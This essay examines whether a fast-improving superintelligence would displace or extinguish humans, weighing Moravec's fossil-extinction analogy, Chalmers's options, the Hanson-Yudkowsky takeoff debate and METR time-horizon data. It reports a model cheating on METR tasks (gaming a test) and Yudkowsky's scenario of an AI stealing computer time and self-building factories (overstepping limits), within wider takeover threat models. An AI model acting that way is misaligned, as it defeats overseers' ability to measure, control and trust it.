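# Would a Fast-Rising Superintelligence Leave Humans Behind? The Comparison with Extinction in the Fossil Record

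## The argument and its origins

Some writers on artificial intelligence compare the future of humanity with the fate of species that died out after better competitors arrived. They argue that machines much more capable than people would drive humans to extinction in the same way. The best-known version comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000.

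Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and gave South America as an example. Ten million years ago, on his account, the sea covered the isthmus of Panama and separated the continent from North America. Marsupials lived there, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. (Marsupials bear their young very early and usually raise them in a pouch, while placental mammals, such as cats, horses and people, nourish them in the womb for much longer.) When the isthmus rose, placental species with slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems came south, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would surely affect humans in the same way. If a slight advantage was enough to eliminate almost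 all the marsupials, a very large one should leave people with even less hope.

The evidence for any story of this kind comes from the fossil record, which consists of the preserved remains and traces of past life, such as bones, teeth, shells and footprints, and the layers of rock that hold them. By dating the layers, palaeontologists learn roughly when a group of organisms first and last appears in a region. They can observe that northern mammals appear and southern ones vanish, but they cannot watch one species drive out another, so they can only infer that the newcomers caused the disappearance. A change of climate at about the same time might also explain it.

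Moravec qualified his forecast by noting that people do not live in a completely free market. Governments collect taxes, and a government that taxed the robot industries could support its population "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy included this condition but still summarized Moravec's view as saying that humans clearly face extinction. *Robots* (1999), a notice of the same book in The Futurist, led instead with a long, idyllic retirement for humanity from about 2050, though one in which people might have the standing of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. The two readings are compatible if the retirement comes first and the succession later.

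Joy had been showing friends a text by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and was surprised to find that Moravec's passage supported it. In Kaczynski's text, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. This scenario, however, involves no contest for resources. When Joy raised these worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

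Whether that answer is any comfort depends on how quickly AI advances. A *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one, which Hillis was in effect assuming, lasts many years.

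### "Left far behind": Good, Vinge and Hawking

The classic argument for a fast takeoff comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1966; usually cited by its copyright date, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The argument does not establish how fast this would happen, since each further improvement might be harder to find than the last. Later writers made speed part of the definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole, a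 higher bar than Good's comparison with any one person.

Good wrote that human intelligence would be left behind, but he drew no conclusion about human survival from that alone. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A timeline of early ideas about AI risk by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as saying in 1959 that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he considered a world in which people became "redundant and ultimately extinct" while a society of machines continued.

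Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

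Vinge also used evolution to make a point about speed. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can test a change only by living with it. Humans can test changes in their heads, and so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. It does not follow that the faster party eliminates the slower one. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility and added that it might not be the most frightening, given the ways people treat animals. Much of his paper recommends "intelligence amplification", which means raising human ability through networks and closer links with computers. He thought this an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

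The physicist Stephen Hawking summarized this argument in 2014, when he was asked about the new software that helped him speak. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that an AI system might start improving its own design without human help, faster and faster. People evolve too slowly to keep up, he thought, and "would be superseded". The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reports his view that genetic engineering might improve the human race, but that the benefit would take about 18 years to appear, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. This doubling is known as Moore's law, a trend observed in the chip industry. At that rate, speed and memory would double twelve times in 18 years, an increase of about 4,000 times.

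The comparison sets human generations against hardware, but a computer with 4,000 times the memory is not 4,000 times as able. The Singularity Institute, a research group that shared Hawking's worry, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law would not solve. Other specialists rejected the worry, or at least its timing. Rollo Carpenter, who built the conversation program Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time, though he granted that nobody could know whether a machine beyond human intelligence would help, sideline or destroy people. *We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert*, a newspaper-style reply to Hawking, held that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties. That objection would defeat the argument only if competition depended on the faculties that machines lack, since a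 competitor can win without matching its rival in everything.

### Machines as rivals in evolution

The idea that machines might succeed people as one species succeeds another long predates Good. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines". As lukeprog quotes it, Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and would, over the ages, find themselves "the inferior race". He recommended destroying every machine immediately. In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, expected that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control.

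Moravec made his own version of the argument two decades before *Robot*. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) argued that intelligent machines threaten human existence, however benevolent they are, because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". A niche is the resources and conditions by which a species lives. Machines only as clever as people would already have the advantage in the human niche, because they would cost less to make and maintain, their makers could design them for a particular job, and they would not tire. They would also improve faster. He estimated that the ancestors of humans went 100 million years between significant changes, while machines were making similar advances in decades. Once cheap machines took over the programming and engineering of further machines, the rate would rise again, until they spread into the universe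 and left people behind "in a figurative cloud of dust".

Most of the later argument is in that essay, with two differences. Moravec allowed that humans would not necessarily become fewer; the machines would multiply faster. He also described a way to keep up, in which a surgeon replaces a living brain piece by piece with a computer simulation of it. This is an early account of *whole-brain emulation*, or uploading, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. He held to that remedy, and in 1995 he urged people to catch up with technology by accelerating their own evolution, according to Elon University's archive of old predictions.

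The marsupial comparison seems to have come late. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that intelligent robots would leave human DNA with no work to do, because it would have lost "the evolutionary race" to a new kind of competitor. The race is a metaphor, and he cited no fossils. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) used the heading "The Short Run", which is also the heading of the marsupial passage in *Robot*, but his precedent there was the cottage workers who lost their trades in the industrial revolution. None of the pre-1993 passages in lukeprog's timeline mentions a case from the fossil record either. This is only weak evidence that Moravec was the first to use one, since lukeprog describes the timeline as incomplete.

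### The argument in five premises

Put together, these strands make an argument with five premises:

1. AI ability rises fast. Once AI systems can improve AI systems, they go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time.
2. Unaided humans cannot follow at that rate.
3. A much abler competitor displaces a weaker one, as the fossil record shows.
4. What holds between species also holds between machines and people.
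5. People cannot join in time, and nothing else protects them. *Joining* here means raising a person's own abilities along with those of the machines, by enhancement, brain implants or emulation.

The conclusion is that people become obsolete and probably extinct. People are *obsolete* when the economy and institutions around them no longer need their work or decisions. A species is *extinct* when its last member has died and it has left no descendants.

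Good supplied the reasoning for the first premise, and Moravec used the marsupials to support the third, but it is hard to find a founder who fully accepted the fifth. Good made an exception for a docile machine, Vinge for intelligence amplification, and Moravec for taxes and emulation. Hawking came closest to accepting it because he thought genetic improvement was too slow, but even he urged people to found colonies on other planets as insurance against technological disaster.

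The fossil comparison is used only in premises 3 and 4, where it provides something like a base rate. If species almost never survive superior competitors, a person who expects humanity to survive one has to explain why this case is different. If the fossils don't support the rule, the burden of proof shifts to those who predict extinction, though their conclusion might still be true on other grounds. The Singularity Institute reached a similar fear without using palaeontology, from the fact that human survival requires scarce resources. The comparison is also no help with speed, since the few thousand years that Moravec gave the marsupials would span more than a hundred human generations, while a fast takeoff would be over in months.

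Premise 3 is wholly empirical, since it concerns past events that no decision can change and that palaeontologists can check. Premise 2 is also empirical and looks secure for a fast takeoff, mainly because of the word "unaided". Natural selection works over many generations, and a fast takeoff would last only a few months. Premise 1 is mixed. How hard each further improvement is to find is a fact about the world, but companies and governments decide how much effort to put into finding it. Premise 4 depends in part on the aims that designers give their machines, whereas marsupials had no influence over what the northern mammals wanted. Moravec himself thought that engineers could construct a robot to enjoy serving people. Premise 5 depends on choices more than any other premise, although choosing to pursue brain emulation will not produce it without the necessary science.

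Vinge and Moravec both doubted that these choices were really open. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Moravec had said much the same in 1978. He argued that evolutionary pressures act on societies as surely as on organisms, and that if the United States halted technological development, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. This is premise 3 applied to countries instead of species, and the marsupials are not evidence for it. It needs support from the history of states and firms, which, unlike mammals, can make agreements with their competitors and break them.

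## What "left behind" can mean

The argument ends in a double conclusion: people become obsolete, and they probably die out. Good's phrase "left far behind" is looser, since the last runner in a race is also far behind and goes home unharmed. Writers who compare people with extinct species tend to slide between five outcomes:

- **Being outperformed:** machines do a task better than any person can.
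- **Obsolescence:** the economy and institutions can do without people.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer decide their own future, because someone or something else can override their choices.
- **Shrinking to a remnant:** a small part of the former population survives, usually in a small part of its former range.
- **Extinction:** nobody is left.

These outcomes are roughly in order of severity, but one need not lead to the next. For each outcome short of extinction, there is a group that reached it without suffering the one below. A single case proves only that the next outcome is avoidable, not how often groups avoid it.

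### Chess players, pensioners, horses and chimpanzees

Chess players have lived with superior competitors for a generation. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and today no person has a realistic chance against a strong program, but people have kept playing. *The Board Report* (2026), a quarterly report by the website Chess.com, gives more than 252 million members at the end of March 2026, 9.7 million daily users and 2.6 billion games in three months. These are the company's own figures, and the membership figure counts accounts, not players, but the growth is recent. According to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, the site has averaged almost 12 million new members a year over its lifetime, about twice its average when it reached 100 million.

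Some people still earn money from chess. Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year* describes a 2023 tour with a $2 million prize pool, and players who became celebrities by streaming their games. Their audience wants to watch people and does not mind that a program would find better moves. An accountant whose clients want only a correct tax return has no such protection. Being outperformed therefore makes people obsolete in some occupations but not in others.

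People can become obsolete without losing control, as pensioners have. The economy manages without their work, yet they own property, vote and decide how to live. The economist Robin Hanson has used them as a model for life among much abler robots. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing it to choosing a country to retire in, where retirees have few skills to offer and so care mostly about whether the inhabitants are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, a column on a debate that included Hanson, wrote that nobody kills retirees for not working. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan describes a similar world around 2100, where AI systems do basically all the work and people live off the land and companies they own.

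Pensioners have protectors whom people might lack in such a world. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have retired parents. Powerful people without such ties to a group have often denied it any property, as slaveholders did. The comparison is therefore only as good as the reasons that machines, or whoever controls them, would have for keeping the rules.

Horses had no control over their lives even when their population peaked, so a group can lose control completely and still be numerous. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives about 26.5 million horses and mules in the United States in 1915, when people decided where nearly all of them lived, worked and bred. Farmers then switched to tractors. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, explained that farmers got more done with tractors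 and cited a study from the American South in which tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for certain jobs. By 1960 only about 3.1 million horses and mules remained, a fall of 88 percent. Between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses turned about 40 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

The number of horses rose again when people found another use for them. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) counts 6.65 million in the United States and divides the industry into racing, recreation and competition. That is about a quarter of the peak, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because the older series left out many recreational horses and included mules. The American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond* puts the worldwide number at more than 58 million.

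Horses and pensioners became obsolete in much the same sense, but their fates differed because horses own nothing. A horse's owner pays for its food and decides whether it breeds, so the number of horses rises and falls with demand. Obsolescence is much more dangerous for a group that has also lost control of the resources it lives on.

Chimpanzees show that a species can lose much of its population without dying out, at least so far. Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes*, assessed the species for the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species. Their estimates for the four subspecies add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals. They think chimpanzees have almost certainly disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo. The western subspecies declined by 80.2 percent between 1990 and 2014, according to Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined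 by more than 80 percent* (2017). According to a study reported by the World Economic Forum (2021), Africa's great apes could lose more than 90 percent of their habitat within 30 years.

Humle and colleagues describe how loggers remove the trees that chimpanzees feed on and new roads let hunters into the forest, where they generally take chimpanzees when they happen to come across them. Ebola has also killed many chimpanzees. Hatred has little to do with these losses, and every country in the chimpanzees' range protects them by law. In some protected areas, such as Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda, numbers are fairly stable. The gap in intelligence between the two species is also far older than the steep decline of recent decades, which has followed the spread of guns, roads, mines and farms. Intelligence did produce the guns and the farms, as a defender of Moravec could reply, but it harmed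 the chimpanzees through what people took from them, and people have taken much less in Nyungwe than elsewhere.

### How a species can disappear from the rocks

Biologists and palaeontologists draw distinctions that partly match these outcomes. Extinction proper ends a lineage. In *pseudoextinction*, a species disappears because it has evolved into another, so its lineage continues. A species may also survive in a refuge, a limited area that its competitors have not reached or do not use. Or it may survive as the domesticated or symbiotic partner of a species that benefits from keeping it alive, as horses and gut bacteria do with humans.

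America's wild horses have a refuge only because people permit it. Kilby reports that about 32,000 horses and burros lived on federal rangeland in March 2006, some 4,000 more than the government's target. The agency in charge sets an upper limit for each area and enforces it through removals and birth control. The herds could double every five years, so their number depends on a decision they have no part in.

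Extinction and pseudoextinction are hard to tell apart because palaeontologists identify most fossil species by shape. Suppose that shells of species A fill the lower layers of a cliff and shells of a similar species B fill the upper ones. A may have slowly changed into B until the shells differed enough for a specialist to give them a new name, or A may have died out and B, a close relative, moved in from elsewhere. In both cases, A has a last appearance in the rock and B appears above it. *Coiling directions in the planktonic foraminifer Pulleniatina*, a study of a group of single-celled, shelled sea organisms, describes such first and last appearances as often arbitrary, because two specialists could divide the same evolving lineage at different points with equally good reason.

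Intermediate shapes can settle the question if enough survive. *Future-proofing the Cenozoic macroperforate planktonic foraminifera phylogeny of Aze & others (2011)* looks for shells that grade from one named species into the next, within a single collection and across successive ones. Foraminifera shells are enormously abundant in ocean sediment. Land mammals leave far fewer remains, so their intermediate forms are more likely to be missing.

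Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, put the problem into a formula. In simplified notation it is

D = E + A + bS

D is the rate at which named species disappear from the fossil record, and E is the rate at which lineages end. A is the rate at which species change into a successor without branching. S is the rate at which lineages branch, and b is the share of branchings in which the parent species splits into two new ones and so loses its name. Only E is extinction in the ordinary sense, but fossil ranges alone give just the total, D.

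A made-up example shows how far apart D and E can be. In one group, new species bud off at a rate of 0.2 per species per million years, species change into successors at 0.2 and species die out at 0.1. In a second group, no species changes into another, new species bud off at 0.4 and species die out at 0.3. In the fossils of both groups, new names appear at 0.4 and old ones disappear at 0.3, although true extinction is three times as frequent in the second. The difference matters in practice. Silvestro and colleagues compared fossils with the family trees of living species in nine groups of organisms. The two kinds of evidence agreed in only three groups under the standard model, but in eight when the researchers allowed for species that change or split into others.

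Pseudoextinction can explain only part of the record. *When Can Clades Be Potentially Resolved with Morphology?* considers simulations in which species often turn into new ones without branching. This kind of change is five times as common as branching or extinction, so only one apparent disappearance in six is a real extinction. The study judges such rates probably unrealistic, partly because many fossil species lived alongside their apparent descendants, which could not happen if the whole ancestral species had turned into the new one. *Forty years later*, a review of the five largest mass extinctions, calls the record "likely replete with pseudo-extinction" but doubts that this distorts the overall patterns much, because palaeontologists usually count genera. Most genera contain several species, so when one vanishes, at least some of its lineages have probably died out. The review adds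 that nobody has yet formally demonstrated this. Pseudoextinction is therefore a more serious problem for conclusions based on a single disappearance than for those based on thousands.

The argument about machines has the same ambiguity. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", yet also that what awaits is "not oblivion". "Usurped" suggests that machines would replace the human line, although "progeny" suggests that they would continue it. Machines would inherit human culture but no human genes, so by the biological definition the outcome would still be extinction. Even if cultural descent counted, a takeoff of a few months would happen to people already alive, whereas biological pseudoextinction harms nobody because it happens over many generations of ordinary births and deaths.

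### Chalmers's four options

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI++" for systems as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He expects them within decades of the first systems that exceed human ability, if nothing intervenes, so his analysis does not require a takeoff within months. He sees four options for people in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

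He finds extinction obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. He is less certain about the morality, because if people had to choose between enhancing themselves and creating an objectively better species, he thinks the moral case could favor either choice. He also thinks machines could cause extinction without being hostile. If a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

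Under isolation, people survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Chalmers worries that people and machines with bodies may compete for space and energy. Separation would reduce this competition but not end it, because a virtual world runs on physical computers, which need land and power. Chalmers also expects many people to dislike this arrangement as a kind of cultural isolationism that is blind to progress elsewhere.

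Inferiority means sharing a world with the machines, though not as their equals. Chalmers fears that this would make human lives much less significant, and that it may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster. He would find it more attractive if they valued human happiness above everything else, but would still much prefer to be their peer. Hanson's comfortable retirement is a form of inferiority, and he relies on law to make it safe. Chalmers objects that a far more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. The objection is strong if the machines could take human property without losing anything themselves. But Hanson assumes that they use the same law to keep the peace with one another, in which case they would lose something by breaking it. The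 disagreement depends on whether they would need that law to include human property owners.

Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains, or by being emulated and then enhanced. The resulting minds would probably keep basic human values, including their imperfections. But to match the machines in speed and capacity, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing the brain part by part, and it is disputed whether the result would be conscious or the same person.

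| Option | Nearest biological outcome | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction without descendants | Some writers count machines as descendants; biologists would not |
| Isolation | Survival in a refuge | People might live apart by choice or by agreement |
| Inferiority | Survival as a domesticated or symbiotic partner | Inferiority also covers wild chimpanzees, which nobody keeps, and pensioners, whom nobody owns |
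| Integration | Pseudoextinction | Integration would change living individuals, while evolution changes a lineage over generations |

Some people might be unable or unwilling to integrate with the machines. Integration would then be closer to budding, in which a new species branches off and the old one continues beside it, than to pseudoextinction without branching, in which the whole species changes. Those who had not joined would still face extinction, isolation or inferiority, and their superiors would now include enhanced humans.

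The two lists also leave out different things. Chalmers classifies how people would stand in relation to the machines, but not how many people there would be, so a remnant of ten thousand and a population of ten billion could both count as isolated. Fossils can provide some evidence about numbers and range, but almost none about control. A palaeontologist comparing the bones of a working horse and a wild one might learn that people had harnessed the first, but not whether its life was better or worse.

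### The claim that needs evidence

Premise 3 was that a much abler competitor displaces a weaker one. Chess programs have displaced people from first place, and tractors displaced horses from their work, but neither kind of displacement is enough for the conclusion. The premise has to mean that the abler party takes so much of the land, food, energy and other resources the weaker one needs that the weaker one can no longer maintain its numbers anywhere, and that no refuge, partnership or legal protection prevents this. A fossil case supports that claim only if the newcomer took the resources, the older lineage died out, and the loss of those resources was the cause.

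## Whether AI would improve faster than people can follow

The fate of outcompeted species matters to people only if a much abler competitor is on its way. Premise 1 was that AI would rise fast, and premise 2 that unaided humans could not follow. Both depend on how fast AI improves, and above all on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to achieve. The simplest model of this is a single equation:

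dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the ability of the leading AI systems on some numerical scale, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent p describes how much gains in ability speed up further progress. If ability rises by 1 percent, the speed of progress rises by about p percent.

When p is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

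| Value of p | Length of the first three doublings | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12, 17 and 24 months | About 26 times the starting level |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | About 1,000 times the starting level |
| 2 | 12, 6 and 3 months | Infinite after two years, on paper |

Nothing can become infinitely capable, so the bottom row means that growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

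In terms of the equation, Good was assuming a high p when he thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A more capable system does more and better research, which raises p, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which lowers it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where the equivalent of p is well below 1. Those industries have kept progressing steadily only by putting more and more effort into research.

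AI research also needs more than intelligence. Researchers need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Suppose an improvement takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. An AI system that writes the code instantly would cut this to five weeks, but cutting it further would require fewer experiments or more chips. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Making and running more chips requires factories, power stations and transmission lines, and building these depends on much besides intelligence.

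For these reasons p is unlikely to stay constant. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates, then slows when it reaches work that AI cannot yet speed up.

### Yudkowsky's reactor and Hanson's tool company

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated these returns in blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very quickly.

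In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report of the same year, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra intelligence a system gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006 the neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. They doubled so slowly only because 0.6 percent of them appeared with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

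Yudkowsky's k differs from p, since a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, as in the middle row of the table. He also warned that he was not arguing by analogy. But the delay has a counterpart in AI, because a system can use better software at once but has to wait for a new chip factory.

He described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the world economy gradually because no single system contributes more than a small part of total progress. In the "intelligence explosion", which he defended, one system improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

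The argument for an intelligence explosion rests partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder. Yudkowsky, who called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, added that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other computers. Growth curves from human history would therefore underestimate how fast it could improve.

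The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but evolution did not itself become more intelligent as it improved brains, and brains are far simpler to feed and house than a data center. The evidence gives little idea of how hard the next improvement would be for an engineer who has already made the easy ones. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires a way around the slowness of physical construction. He imagined that the AI would design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular factories and then faster processors. Without some such shortcut, the intelligence explosion would have to wait for ordinary factories once the gains from software ran out.

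To examine the question, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools and plans to work in secret until it can take over most industries. He argued that such loops are common but usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the tools in detail and had a skilled team, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

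He also argued that the winner's lead depends on how easily information leaks. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but farming and industry left a much smaller gap between the leaders and the rest, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. A company can copy a competitor's product, while a marsupial could not copy a placental's nervous system. Yudkowsky replied that how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input also matters, and that this explains why human brains succeeded and Engelbart failed.

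That reply identifies the weak point in Hanson's example. Engelbart's tools got better, but the people using them did not get smarter, so his project could not test a loop in which the researcher itself improves. Hanson's observation about small insights is harder to dismiss, but it does not necessarily mean that people could keep up. If progress consists mostly of small steps, AI systems that are good at taking them could speed it up without any major insight.

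Hanson's alternative also involves rapid growth. According to Yudkowsky, whose account of the combustion view Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson expected the world economy to double every one to twelve months once machines could replace human workers. A larger economy need not contain more capable minds, but people whose abilities stayed fixed would soon contribute almost nothing to it. The two men disagreed more about whether one system would get far ahead of the others than about whether unaided people could keep up.

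### The follower's lag

People might also improve themselves, only later than the machines. The *follower's lag*, L, is the time by which human enhancement trails the leading AI systems, so that enhanced people have today the abilities that the machines had L years ago. If the ability of the machines doubles every D years, it has doubled L/D times since then, and the machines are ahead by a factor of

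2^(L/D)

If the lag is ten years and the doubling time D is four months, the machines double their ability 30 times and are ahead by a factor of 2^30, about a billion. If D is five years, they double it only twice and are ahead by a factor of 4. The same formula applies to Hawking's comparison of human generations with computer hardware. Ten years is only an illustration, since genetic enhancement, implants and emulation would take very different lengths of time.

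As long as L and D stay the same, the gap stays constant, even though both sides keep improving. If p is above 1, D gets shorter and a follower with a fixed lag falls further behind. If p is below 1, D gets longer and the gap narrows. In the table's p = 1/2 case, the gap for followers who start ten years late is a factor of 26 when they start, about 3 ten years after that, and about 1.5 forty years after they start.

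Unaided people's abilities stay roughly where they are, so their lag behind AI grows by a year every year instead of staying fixed. As long as AI keeps improving, even quite slowly, it will eventually be far beyond them, so Premise 2 is true even of slow growth that lasts.

The formula is exact but relies on imprecise inputs. A factor of a billion has no clear meaning unless we specify what is a billion times larger, and there is no unit of intelligence. The best-known measurement of AI progress today uses the length of tasks instead.

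### What METR measures

METR, a research organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, gives software tasks to skilled people and to AI systems, and records how long the people take and how often each AI system succeeds. It then fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A system with a two-hour horizon is likely to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon does not measure how long the system can work on its own, and that AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

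In January, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. It reports that in March 2024 Claude could do tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later it could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, tasks that take 12 hours.

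The four-month doubling time in the example above is therefore realistic for task length, but extending it for ten years gives absurd results. Thirty doublings from a horizon of 16 hours would give tasks that take a person more than eight million working years, and no such tasks exist to test. How task length relates to intelligence is equally uncertain. Someone who can manage a two-day project is not twice as intelligent as someone who can manage only a one-day project. If intelligence rose by the same amount each time the horizon doubled, exponential growth in task length would mean only linear growth in intelligence. The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

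METR's tasks also differ from the work in most jobs. Nearly all come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. AI systems do worse on messier work. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced colleague would. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

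The measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks. In the January version, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks and 89 days with the newer one. The change of tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in the human times might cut the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any cut from 0 to 60 percent. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

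In June, for example, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR (2026) treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. By mid-2026, then, the test could still show that the leading models had improved a great deal, but it could no longer show whether their improvement was speeding up.

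Even a clear speed-up would not show that AI was driving its own progress, because other inputs have also been growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Isolating AI's effect on its own progress requires asking how fast AI would improve if these outside inputs stopped growing.

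### How much AI speeds up AI research

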